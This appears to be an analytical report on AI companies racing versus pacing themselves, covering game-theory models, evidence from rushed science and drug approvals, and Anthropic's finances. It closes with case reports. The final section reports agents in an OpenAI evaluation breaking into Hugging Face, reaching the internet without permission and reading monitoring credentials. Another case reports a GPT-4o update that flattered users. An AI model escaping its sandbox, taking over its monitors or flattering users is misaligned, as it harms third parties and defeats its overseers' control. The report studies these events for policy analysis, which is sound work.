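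Even when both firms would gain from pacing, a firm that expects its rival to race regardless may race too. The rival's progress hurts it either way, so it compares the hazard only with the growth from its own capability, and it keeps racing unless λ exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, this second cutoff is 25% a year. Between 10% and 25%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above 25%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

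A firm that is ahead can start the cooperation by waiting for its rival to catch up. Both then advance as fast as safety progresses. The threat of a permanent race if either cheats can also keep both firms cooperating. Faster safety progress makes cooperation easier because the firms give up less by pacing themselves. If g were 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall to 4% and 10%.

Hidden models weaken this threat. In an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals see a new AI model only when its maker deploys it. A firm that cheats can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts, and the rival never closes the gap. In the example with a 15% hazard, pacing survives only if models stay hidden for no more than about 2.4 years. With an 11% hazard, the limit is about five months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten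 the delay by reporting on models before release. Their extension assumes that hidden models are harmless until deployment. The break-in at Hugging Face contradicts that assumption and gives outsiders a further reason to want internal models disclosed.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if all their competitors joined. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, examines this situation with firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, they both stop no later than the point where another step forward would raise a firm's profit by a smaller percentage than it would raise the hazard, even if the rival stood still.

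If each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens in every equilibrium if each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop. Faster detection does not always help, because each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore make an early stop impossible at first, until further improvement makes it possible again.

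Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the information in their model is about who is ahead, and teams cannot respond to one another afterwards. A company that learns its rival has slowed down has a reason to do the same, while one that learns its rival is almost level may have a reason to take more risks. An evaluator might avoid some of that danger by confirming that a company is respecting a speed limit without revealing exactly how good its models are.

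### Copying rivals and fear of falling behind

The models so far assume that companies calculate their best strategy. In evolutionary models, companies tend to copy whatever has worked for others. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares developers who take precautions with developers who skip them, who advance s times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster. When the final prize is large, developers as a group do better with precautions if the chance of losing everything is above 1 − 1/s, but taking precautions becomes the more common behaviour only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s).

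If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads even though the developers would be better off if everyone were careful. Below 33%, the group gains from taking the risk, and punishing fast developers can hold back useful innovation. Han and colleagues find that rewarding careful developers avoids this problem, but their calculation includes only the developers' own gains and losses, so a risk that benefits the group could still be bad for society.

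*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises such models for focusing on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context. Companies can also cooperate, for example by sharing safety tests or looking for flaws in each other's models.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played a race in pairs for money. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The player who was ahead at the end won a 100-unit prize. A winner who had made unsafe choices might lose everything, and the chance rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

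The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Attitudes to risk did not predict players' choices either. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, the best predictor was the opponent's last move. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would make one too. Players who were behind also took more risks, although that result was weaker.

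The size of the prize may be part of the explanation. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose safely each expect 59 units. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe choice, that player has a 10% chance of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, and so expects about 99 units. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people match their rivals' risks, but under rules that strongly reward a tiny lead. Every player had a rival, so the experiment doesn't compare them with people working alone. The disaster also hurt only the person who took the risk. Company leaders facing a shared catastrophe might be more careful, or less careful if they expected others to bear most of the damage.

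### Whether restraint needs a government

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would fail, because each company would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that self-interested firms can restrain themselves if the hazard is high enough and each can see what the other is doing. The results differ mainly because firms can retaliate in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Gan's. Gan acknowledges that the results could change if companies could see who was ahead or change their strategies over time.

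A 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months is an average hazard of about 92% a year, far above the 25% cutoff in the worked case. A 25% chance over the same period is about 19% a year, which falls in the range where both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the danger is as great as Gan's main scenario assumes, and companies believe it, they should find it easier to restrain themselves than Gan's conclusion suggests. However, AI companies may expect profits to grow much faster than in the worked case, which would raise both cutoffs.

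Other conditions for voluntary restraint look harder to meet. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, but the frontier has several developers in more than one country, and one that refused to slow down could undo the others' restraint. The strongest models are also unreleased, so cheating is hard to detect. A government could help by verifying what each company has built, without setting every company's speed. But if the hazard to the companies themselves is below the lower cutoff, verification would only confirm that they are all racing. Slowing them down would then take a binding limit or a charge for the harm to others.

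The two approaches have different implications for deployment. Gan's common rule limits only research. At the coordinated share, companies would use almost 95% of their chips to serve customers, so existing models could spread faster while better ones took longer to arrive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals also learn from deployment how far a company has got, so a rule that delays releases can make restraint harder to sustain. With an 11% hazard in the worked case, pacing can withstand at most five months of secrecy, so a compulsory six-month test before release would be too long unless evaluators reported on the model in the meantime.

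## Evidence from rushed releases in other fields

In models of racing, competitors who fear being beaten take less care. AI has had too few major releases to test this properly, and companies publish little about how carefully they prepared each one. Biologists and drug regulators have made thousands of similar decisions about when work was ready, and researchers can check how well the work turned out.

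### Scientists who fear a rival

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), projects that finish second are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21% fewer citations. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records objective quality measures for every structure, such as the level of detail the experiment captured.

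The sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first determined for its protein. Hill and Stein used facts known in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers, to predict how many citations each structure would attract. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The promising proteins had about a 10% chance of being in a race between teams, compared with 6% for the others. University and company laboratories also finished the promising proteins' structures sooner but at lower quality. The gap was 0.7 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

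Promising proteins may be harder to work on, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole quality gap. Adjusting for protein size reduced the gap by only about 10%, and the gap persisted when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist. They also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only 19% of their structures. If difficulty explained the whole gap, these groups' quality should have fallen just as much on promising proteins, but it fell by less than half as much. Another test used human proteins, which attract more races, perhaps because they matter more to medicine, but are no more complex than other proteins.

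| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins | 2.5 months | 0.7 |
| The same, minus the pattern in structural genomics groups | Over 4 months | 0.4 |
| Human and other proteins | 2 months | 0.2 |

*Hill and Stein's estimates of how rushing affects protein research.*

In one result that fits less well, laboratories finished proteins about five months sooner when those proteins turned out to be in a race, but the quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the danger of a race, whether or not a rival exists, and that the study's record of actual races is a poor measure of that danger. This is plausible because teams work in secret, but it means the estimated loss of quality rests on indirect measures of competition.

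Hill and Stein avoided that problem with a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, that a competing team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They scored only 3.4% lower on a list of checks, such as repeating key experiments. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered. Roughly one in ten scientists replied, and they described what they would do, not what they had done. Still, their answers suggest that most of the time people save under pressure doesn't come from cutting the most obvious checks.

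Other scientists eventually recover about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. When someone improves a structure, it takes 3.1 years on average, so saving a few months on the first version can delay a good one by years. The scientists usually have to repeat the whole experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, but they attribute all of the work they count to racing and do not subtract the value of having the first version sooner.

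### Races in the laboratory

In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, participants played for real money and tended to match their opponents' risks. Every player had a rival, so the experiment couldn't show how people would act without one. Hill and Stein's survey varied the level of competition, but it asked about imaginary projects. Together the two studies give some support to the idea that rivalry reduces care, though neither observed real developers making safety decisions when they had something to lose.

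Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players who chose unsafely in the first round were more likely to do so later. By contrast, a player's previous move did not reliably predict the next one after the researchers accounted for the opponent's move and the state of the race. Early restraint might therefore matter more than its direct effect on risk suggests, because it changes what the opponent sees. The finding was exploratory, however, and a cautious first move may only show that the player is cautious.

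To explain the pattern, the researchers simulated players who gradually adopt more successful strategies. When the maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, always taking risks did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with a risk and then respond to the opponent, and at 90%, to start safely and then respond. In this version, players strongly favoured the most successful strategies. The version that best fitted the experiment had much more random behaviour, so the simulation is better at explaining how such habits could spread than at predicting what any one player will do.

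Earlier contest experiments reviewed by Fernández Domingos and Han also found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward. The effect varies with the rules and players' past results.

### Regulators who face a deadline

Deadlines can have a similar effect even without a rival. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return must review 90% of drugs on time. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For others, it was 12 months at first and later 10. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 approvals. Under the new deadlines, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve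 times as likely as in the eighth.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, reported with Zucker and Avorn in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline caused more safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter acknowledged them but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports that, in the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful would noticeably change the result.

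The 2012 study followed 337 drugs and controlled for disease, novelty, priority status and the company's experience. Approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a new black-box warning (a prominent label about a serious danger) by 3.3 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.9.

Reviewers might approve the easy drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until the deadline, which would produce the same pattern even if they reviewed every drug with equal care. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also compared the drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at a similar stage of review before deadlines existed, and the result held. But *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites two analyses, from 2008 and 2017, that challenge the robustness of the original findings.

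Cohen and colleagues add evidence from deadlines not set by law. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in Asia, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States. Because these increases follow local holidays, differences between drugs can't easily explain them.

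Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including more deaths, even after adjustment for the disease and the size of the market. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to reach reviewers at the end of the year. Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure because widely used drugs generate more of them. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year.

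In these studies the regulators were in a hurry, so the results are weak evidence of how competition affects drug companies. The nearest equivalent in AI is a safety team that has to finish testing by a launch date its company has already announced. Carpenter and colleagues' data on advisory committees suggest that deadlines cut short the last stage of review, when the FDA discusses a drug's risks and how to warn people about them. An AI company in the same position might complete its main tests but have too little time to act on the results.

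### The cost of waiting

Congress introduced the deadlines because patients and drug companies complained that the FDA was too slow. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, approving it two months late leads to about 1,700 deaths, which is more than the lower estimate of yearly deaths from all rushed reviews.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe how much patients gained from earlier approval. If regulators are normally too cautious, a rushed review could do more good than harm, even with more side effects. Even then, relaxing the standard only in December would make little sense. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that deadlines may be worthwhile overall if they speed up decisions enough. The drug studies are therefore stronger evidence that haste increases faults than that the drugs were approved too early.

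Removing competition does not have to delay the release of results. Structural genomics groups released a structure about seven months after collecting the data, while other laboratories took about 20. The groups were faster partly because they worked on simpler proteins and partly because they rarely waited to write a paper first. Their work on promising proteins was still better. Competition can therefore lead people to rush their work but hold back the finished result until they can claim credit for it.

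### Companies that join the stock market

Investors can also change how a company develops new products. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that completed a stock-market listing with those that applied for one but withdrew. Stronger companies may be more likely to complete a listing, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so Bernstein used movements in the NASDAQ index shortly after each application. A fall in the index leads some companies to withdraw for reasons that have little to do with their research.

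After companies went public, the quality of their own inventions fell, as measured by their patents. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. Bernstein (2011), an earlier version of the paper, estimated a 50% decline in novelty. However, the listed companies also hired new people and bought inventions from outside. Besides stopping a company from listing, a weak stock market might affect it in other ways, such as by making private funding harder to find.

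Patents don't show whether a company released its products too soon. *Going Public* (2015), which is closer to that subject, predicts that newly listed companies will introduce more innovations but fewer breakthroughs, because investors reward short-term results. For AI, that would mean frequent, modest upgrades, which could be safer than rare, large jumps in capability if most of the danger comes from the size of each step.

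Access to money can affect innovation more than pressure from impatient investors does. Acharya and Xu studied companies close to the threshold at which NASDAQ delists them. Companies that lost their listing invested less in innovation and produced less of it in industries that depend on outside finance, but not in industries that fund their own investments. Frontier AI development needs a great deal of outside money, so a listing could mainly speed it up by funding more of it, whatever the effect on the care taken over each release.

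### What carries over to AI

Developers can patch a hosted chatbot for everyone at once, so when the fault is a wrong answer or a clumsy feature, rushing should waste less money in AI than in protein research. Drugs are a closer comparison when a fault does lasting harm.

AI developers can also learn about common faults soon after release, because millions of people may be using a chatbot, whereas a drug's side effects may take years to appear. Extra testing is worth more for faults that users would not notice or report. Even then, it helps only if the extra time improves the product. Hill and Stein note that their argument fits work that improves steadily with effort and may not apply where quality depends on unpredictable breakthroughs. If making AI safe requires a new idea, three more months of the same tests may achieve little.

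These measured effects cannot simply be applied to AI, because the worst possible harm is so different. A poor protein structure wastes research money, and a dangerous drug can kill thousands of people, but neither threatens everyone. Rare disasters are also hard to detect in this kind of data. If rushing tripled the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.3% per release, there would still be a 77% chance of seeing no disasters in 88 rushed releases. The drug studies could find a threefold difference only because severe problems were fairly common.

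People may rush their work even when others can check its quality. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, yet biologists rushed the most important ones because being first brought more credit. AI customers can judge speed and accuracy, and in Tsoy's model, competition can make companies invest more in preventing errors that cost those customers money. But customers have much less reason to check whether an AI model would help a criminal attack someone else. AI developers therefore have even less to gain from taking their time on that kind of safety than the biologists had on their structures, because the biologists' colleagues could at least see the result.

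## What company finances show about the value of releasing early

Releasing first can earn an AI company billions of dollars, whereas a biologist who publishes first gets a better journal and more citations. The company may be relying on that money, because it orders computing power years before it knows how many customers it will have. In October 2026, Anthropic published its accounts in a Form S-1, which US companies file before selling shares to the public. The figures allow a rough estimate of what a late release costs a frontier developer.

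### Fast growth and thin profits

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth slowed and the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
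| Growth since the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

*Anthropic's results in 2026. The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations.*

Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to computing bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year deals. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

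The net loss was far larger, at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment (ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, so its recorded debt grew as the company became more valuable. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that the business generated about $3.5 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

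OpenAI has published less. Its revenue passed a rate of $40 billion a year in July, when Anthropic's passed $65 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). The two figures may not be comparable, because Anthropic records sales through cloud marketplaces gross, counting everything the customer pays, including the cloud provider's cut (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, First Read*, 2026). Google's AI revenue is even harder to isolate, because much of it comes through search and cloud computing.

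### Computing ordered in advance

By November, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate and about three times what the company was spending on computing in the second quarter. Customers have committed to much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, and that contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

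Fixed spending commitments make a delay more expensive because the company saves less by waiting. Suppose a new model would bring in $3 billion of extra revenue over three months and need $1 billion of computing to serve its users. If the company can cancel the computing, a three-month delay costs it $2 billion. If it has to pay for the chips anyway, the delay costs $3 billion. Society also loses if the chips sit idle, but not if someone else can use them.

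This effect is probably smaller for Anthropic than in the example. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of the year, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Losing a dollar of sales therefore costs it about 85 cents if it can cancel the computing and a full dollar if it can't. It could also use spare chips for research, or to replace some of its expensive short-term computing. Some of its commitments can also be cancelled. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts and equipment leases, of which 70% are non-cancellable, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that the contracts with SpaceX can be ended with 90 days' notice.

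*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) recommends that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. For Anthropic, 90 days' worth of the $70 billion is about $17 billion. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its existing models would continue to earn money during the delay, so it could easily survive one. But the commitments for later years are about six times what Anthropic has available, so it needs either rapid growth or investors who keep expecting it.

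### What Anthropic tells its investors

In the filing, Anthropic warns that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company postponed training a new base model while it strengthened its defences against theft. The postponement is evidence that Anthropic will accept some delay, but only weak evidence that it will make sacrifices for the public, because the defences also protect one of its most valuable assets. Anthropic also delayed development rather than the release of a finished model.

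In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. He writes that the company's core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that it tells investors it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. This matches the position of a company in Gan's model, which would accept a rule that applied to every company but not a delay that it alone observed.

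Anthropic also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company's ability to measure whether its models share its aims may decline, because the models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) adds that Anthropic calls its safeguards against misuse "incomplete". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so a long list is weak evidence of how likely each risk is. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

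Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The company warns that this duty may conflict with its financial performance. It also acknowledges that commercial goals and competitive pressure influence safety decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). The duty permits directors to give up profit for safety but does not specify how much.

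It therefore matters who does the balancing. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders have little power to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma notes that they could sue only after holding at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and would have to keep that stake throughout the case.

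Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported a first-day rise of 17%, which brought the company's value to roughly $1.75 trillion. That is about 26 times a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate, so shareholders are paying mostly for growth that has not happened yet. Bad news about growth can therefore cost them far more than the lost sales themselves. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that early reports of the third-quarter results lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. Before the listing, Tully put the company's value at $1.8 trillion or more, so a 4% fall would be about $72 billion, over four times the quarter's revenue. Prediction markets are a crude measure, but the comparison suggests why a company that needs investors' money might fear a weak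 quarter.

### Market share after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. About two weeks later, Reuters reported that Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending recorded by Ramp, an expense-management platform, and Claude Fable for about 8%. During one week in September, OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

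Ramp's figures compare two models, so Anthropic's total share, which includes its other models, was higher than 8%. The figures cover only businesses that use Ramp and may miss AI that a business buys as part of a larger cloud bill. OpenRouter's figures leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and direct contracts with developers, and they probably exaggerate how quickly other customers switch. Neither comparison distinguishes between customers OpenAI took from Anthropic and customers who were spending more on AI in total.

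Astra cannot fully explain Anthropic's weaker quarter, because two of the quarter's three months had passed before the launch. Mowshowitz also blames users' dislike of several Claude Opus models and problems with how Fable retains data. Anthropic says price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Mills describes further pressure from open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are often cheaper to run.

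Suppose an early release moved five percentage points of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue from one to the other for three months. At July's revenue rates, that would be $1.3 billion, or about $1.1 billion after the cost of serving the customers. A company that bore 10% of the harm from its release would accept up to $11 billion of total expected harm for that gain alone. The gain would be larger if the customers stayed for years, but investors told Reuters that they expect the lead to change hands repeatedly.

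Sales figures can show how much a company stood to gain from releasing early, but not whether it released early for that reason. A company that finished its tests could report the same revenue as one that cut them short to catch a rival. A Reuters report comes closer to showing motive. Three sources said that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. One person also said that Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision, so competition may have prompted the discussion without determining its outcome.

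### When waiting pays

The same finances also show why a company might be cautious. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year when it filed, up from 950 in September 2025. If these customers can switch to a better model at short notice, they can also leave after a serious failure. Suppose a rushed release might cause a failure that drives away a tenth of Anthropic's usage-based business revenue for a year. At the rate of early 2026, the company would lose about $2.2 billion after serving costs. A month's head start in the market-share example is worth about $370 million, so the company would wait only if the chance of such a failure exceeded about one in six. Concern for reliability can therefore prevent a reckless release, but may not prevent a slightly premature one.

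Shareholders would lose much more from an accident that destroyed the company than they would gain from releasing early. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $1.75 billion, more than the $1.1 billion gain from a three-month head start. This is a strong reason to doubt that a developer would knowingly take such a risk for a few months' sales.

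This argument has limits, though. Suppose releasing early adds a 0.05% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage and wipes out the company. The expected damage to everyone is $5 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is about $0.9 billion, so they still gain by releasing. The argument also fails if managers believe a rival will take the same risk anyway, or if falling behind would destroy much of the company's value.

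Developing models less often would save money as well. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's computing expenses for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion. If serving customers cost $2.4 billion, development cost about $6.5 billion. (Kahn's figure for development is $9.7 billion, apparently on a wider definition.) Cutting development by a quarter would have saved about $1.6 billion, as much as the company's adjusted operating profit for the half-year. But Anthropic would save that money only where it could cancel the computing, and it would keep its customers only if rivals slowed down too.

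### How investors react to slowing down

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public-benefit status might lead some investors to value the shares less. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, even though Anthropic had told investors about the training delay and the possible conflict between its mission and their returns. However, nobody can observe what investors would have paid for the same company without its public-benefit duties.

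OpenAI's chief executive said on 12 September that the company would not list its shares in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to do so. The delay relieved OpenAI of some pressure from public investors. But the company did not also postpone its model Astra, which it had released nine days before the announcement.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's shares rose on news of commitments to slow down. If investors cared only about speed, they should have sold. But Gan's model would also predict a rise if investors expected rivals to slow down as well, and they could welcome a joint slowdown even if it left users worse off.

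One day's trading is weak evidence because Anthropic's share price has swung widely. Thomas Terrats, in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026), reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week of listing. By 4 December they were at around $120, about 45% above $83, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). A researcher would therefore have to compare Anthropic's movement with that of similar companies on the same day. An unexpected delay by one listed developer, while its rivals carried on as planned, would be a better test of how much investors value an early release.

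## Release decisions made under commercial pressure

A company's financial accounts show what an early release could earn, but not how its managers chose when speed and safety conflicted. Company documents, outside investigators and reporters with inside sources partly explain a few such decisions made since 2025. These case reports can suggest how commercial pressure affects release decisions, but not how often it does.

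Famous cases are also a biased sample, because restraint is less visible than haste. Haste becomes public when a product fails or an employee complains, but a company that quietly spends another month on tests seldom makes the news. Suppose a company delays ten models for safety and announces two of the delays, and rushes four models, three of which go wrong in public. Outsiders see three hasty decisions and two careful ones, although careful decisions were more than twice as common. Other biases make the company look more careful, because it can publicize the delays that reflect well on it, and rushed releases that do no harm usually stay hidden.

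### Less time for testing in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside testers had to check its newest models from months to days. Some had less than a week with o3, which was about to launch, compared with about six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations may be right. Automation speeds up the checks a company already knows how to run, but a danger that testers first notice after two months is probably one that nobody had written a check for.

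Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its usual tests had gone well, and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' response. The update reached everyone on 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

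Commercial pressure is the obvious explanation for OpenAI putting customers' approval ahead of its experts' advice, but a company that cared only about its users might also have trusted their ratings over a few testers' unease. The case counts against the argument that customers make companies careful, because the customers in the trial liked the fault. It better fits the argument for patching models after release, since OpenAI could correct a hosted model for everyone within days.

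OpenAI was more cautious that summer with an open-weight model, which it could not patch after release. In July 2025 it postponed the launch for a second time. Its chief executive said the company needed time for more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. OpenAI may also have used the time to improve the model, which outsiders could not have distinguished from a delay for safety.

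### A model for selected customers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. According to the company, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and criminals could have used the same ability to attack that software. Anthropic therefore gave access to selected organisations that could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

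This decision looks like costly restraint because Anthropic turned away customers while competing for revenue, but commercial motives could also have favored it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the preview's price at $125 per million output tokens, about three times the $40 that Anthropic later charged for Claude Fable 5.2. A company with too few chips to serve everyone loses less revenue by limiting an expensive model to a small group, and warning that the model is too powerful for general sale also advertises it.

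Anthropic has since made restricted access a regular practice. In November it released Fable 5.2 to everyone with strong safeguards, and offered the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5.2, to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Developers therefore have options besides releasing a model to everyone or delaying it. If the safeguards work, most customers can get most of the benefit early while fewer people get the dangerous abilities.

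### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) uses OpenAI's own technical report to describe what the company knew beforehand. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

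The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, in the same month. But the company's account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal-only research model. No published evidence shows that staff kept the evaluation running to meet a launch date. They may have mistaken an early warning for a minor technical problem.

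Competition could still have contributed by leaving too little time to secure the test environment. OpenAI's training may have contributed too, since Sabin reports that it sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks that gave agents no safe way to stop. A company in no hurry could have made the same mistakes, though it might have had more time to notice them.

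OpenAI's next steps are better evidence about release decisions. It deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model, and slowed work on it. Eleven days later it announced that it had paused some aspects of training for two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra.

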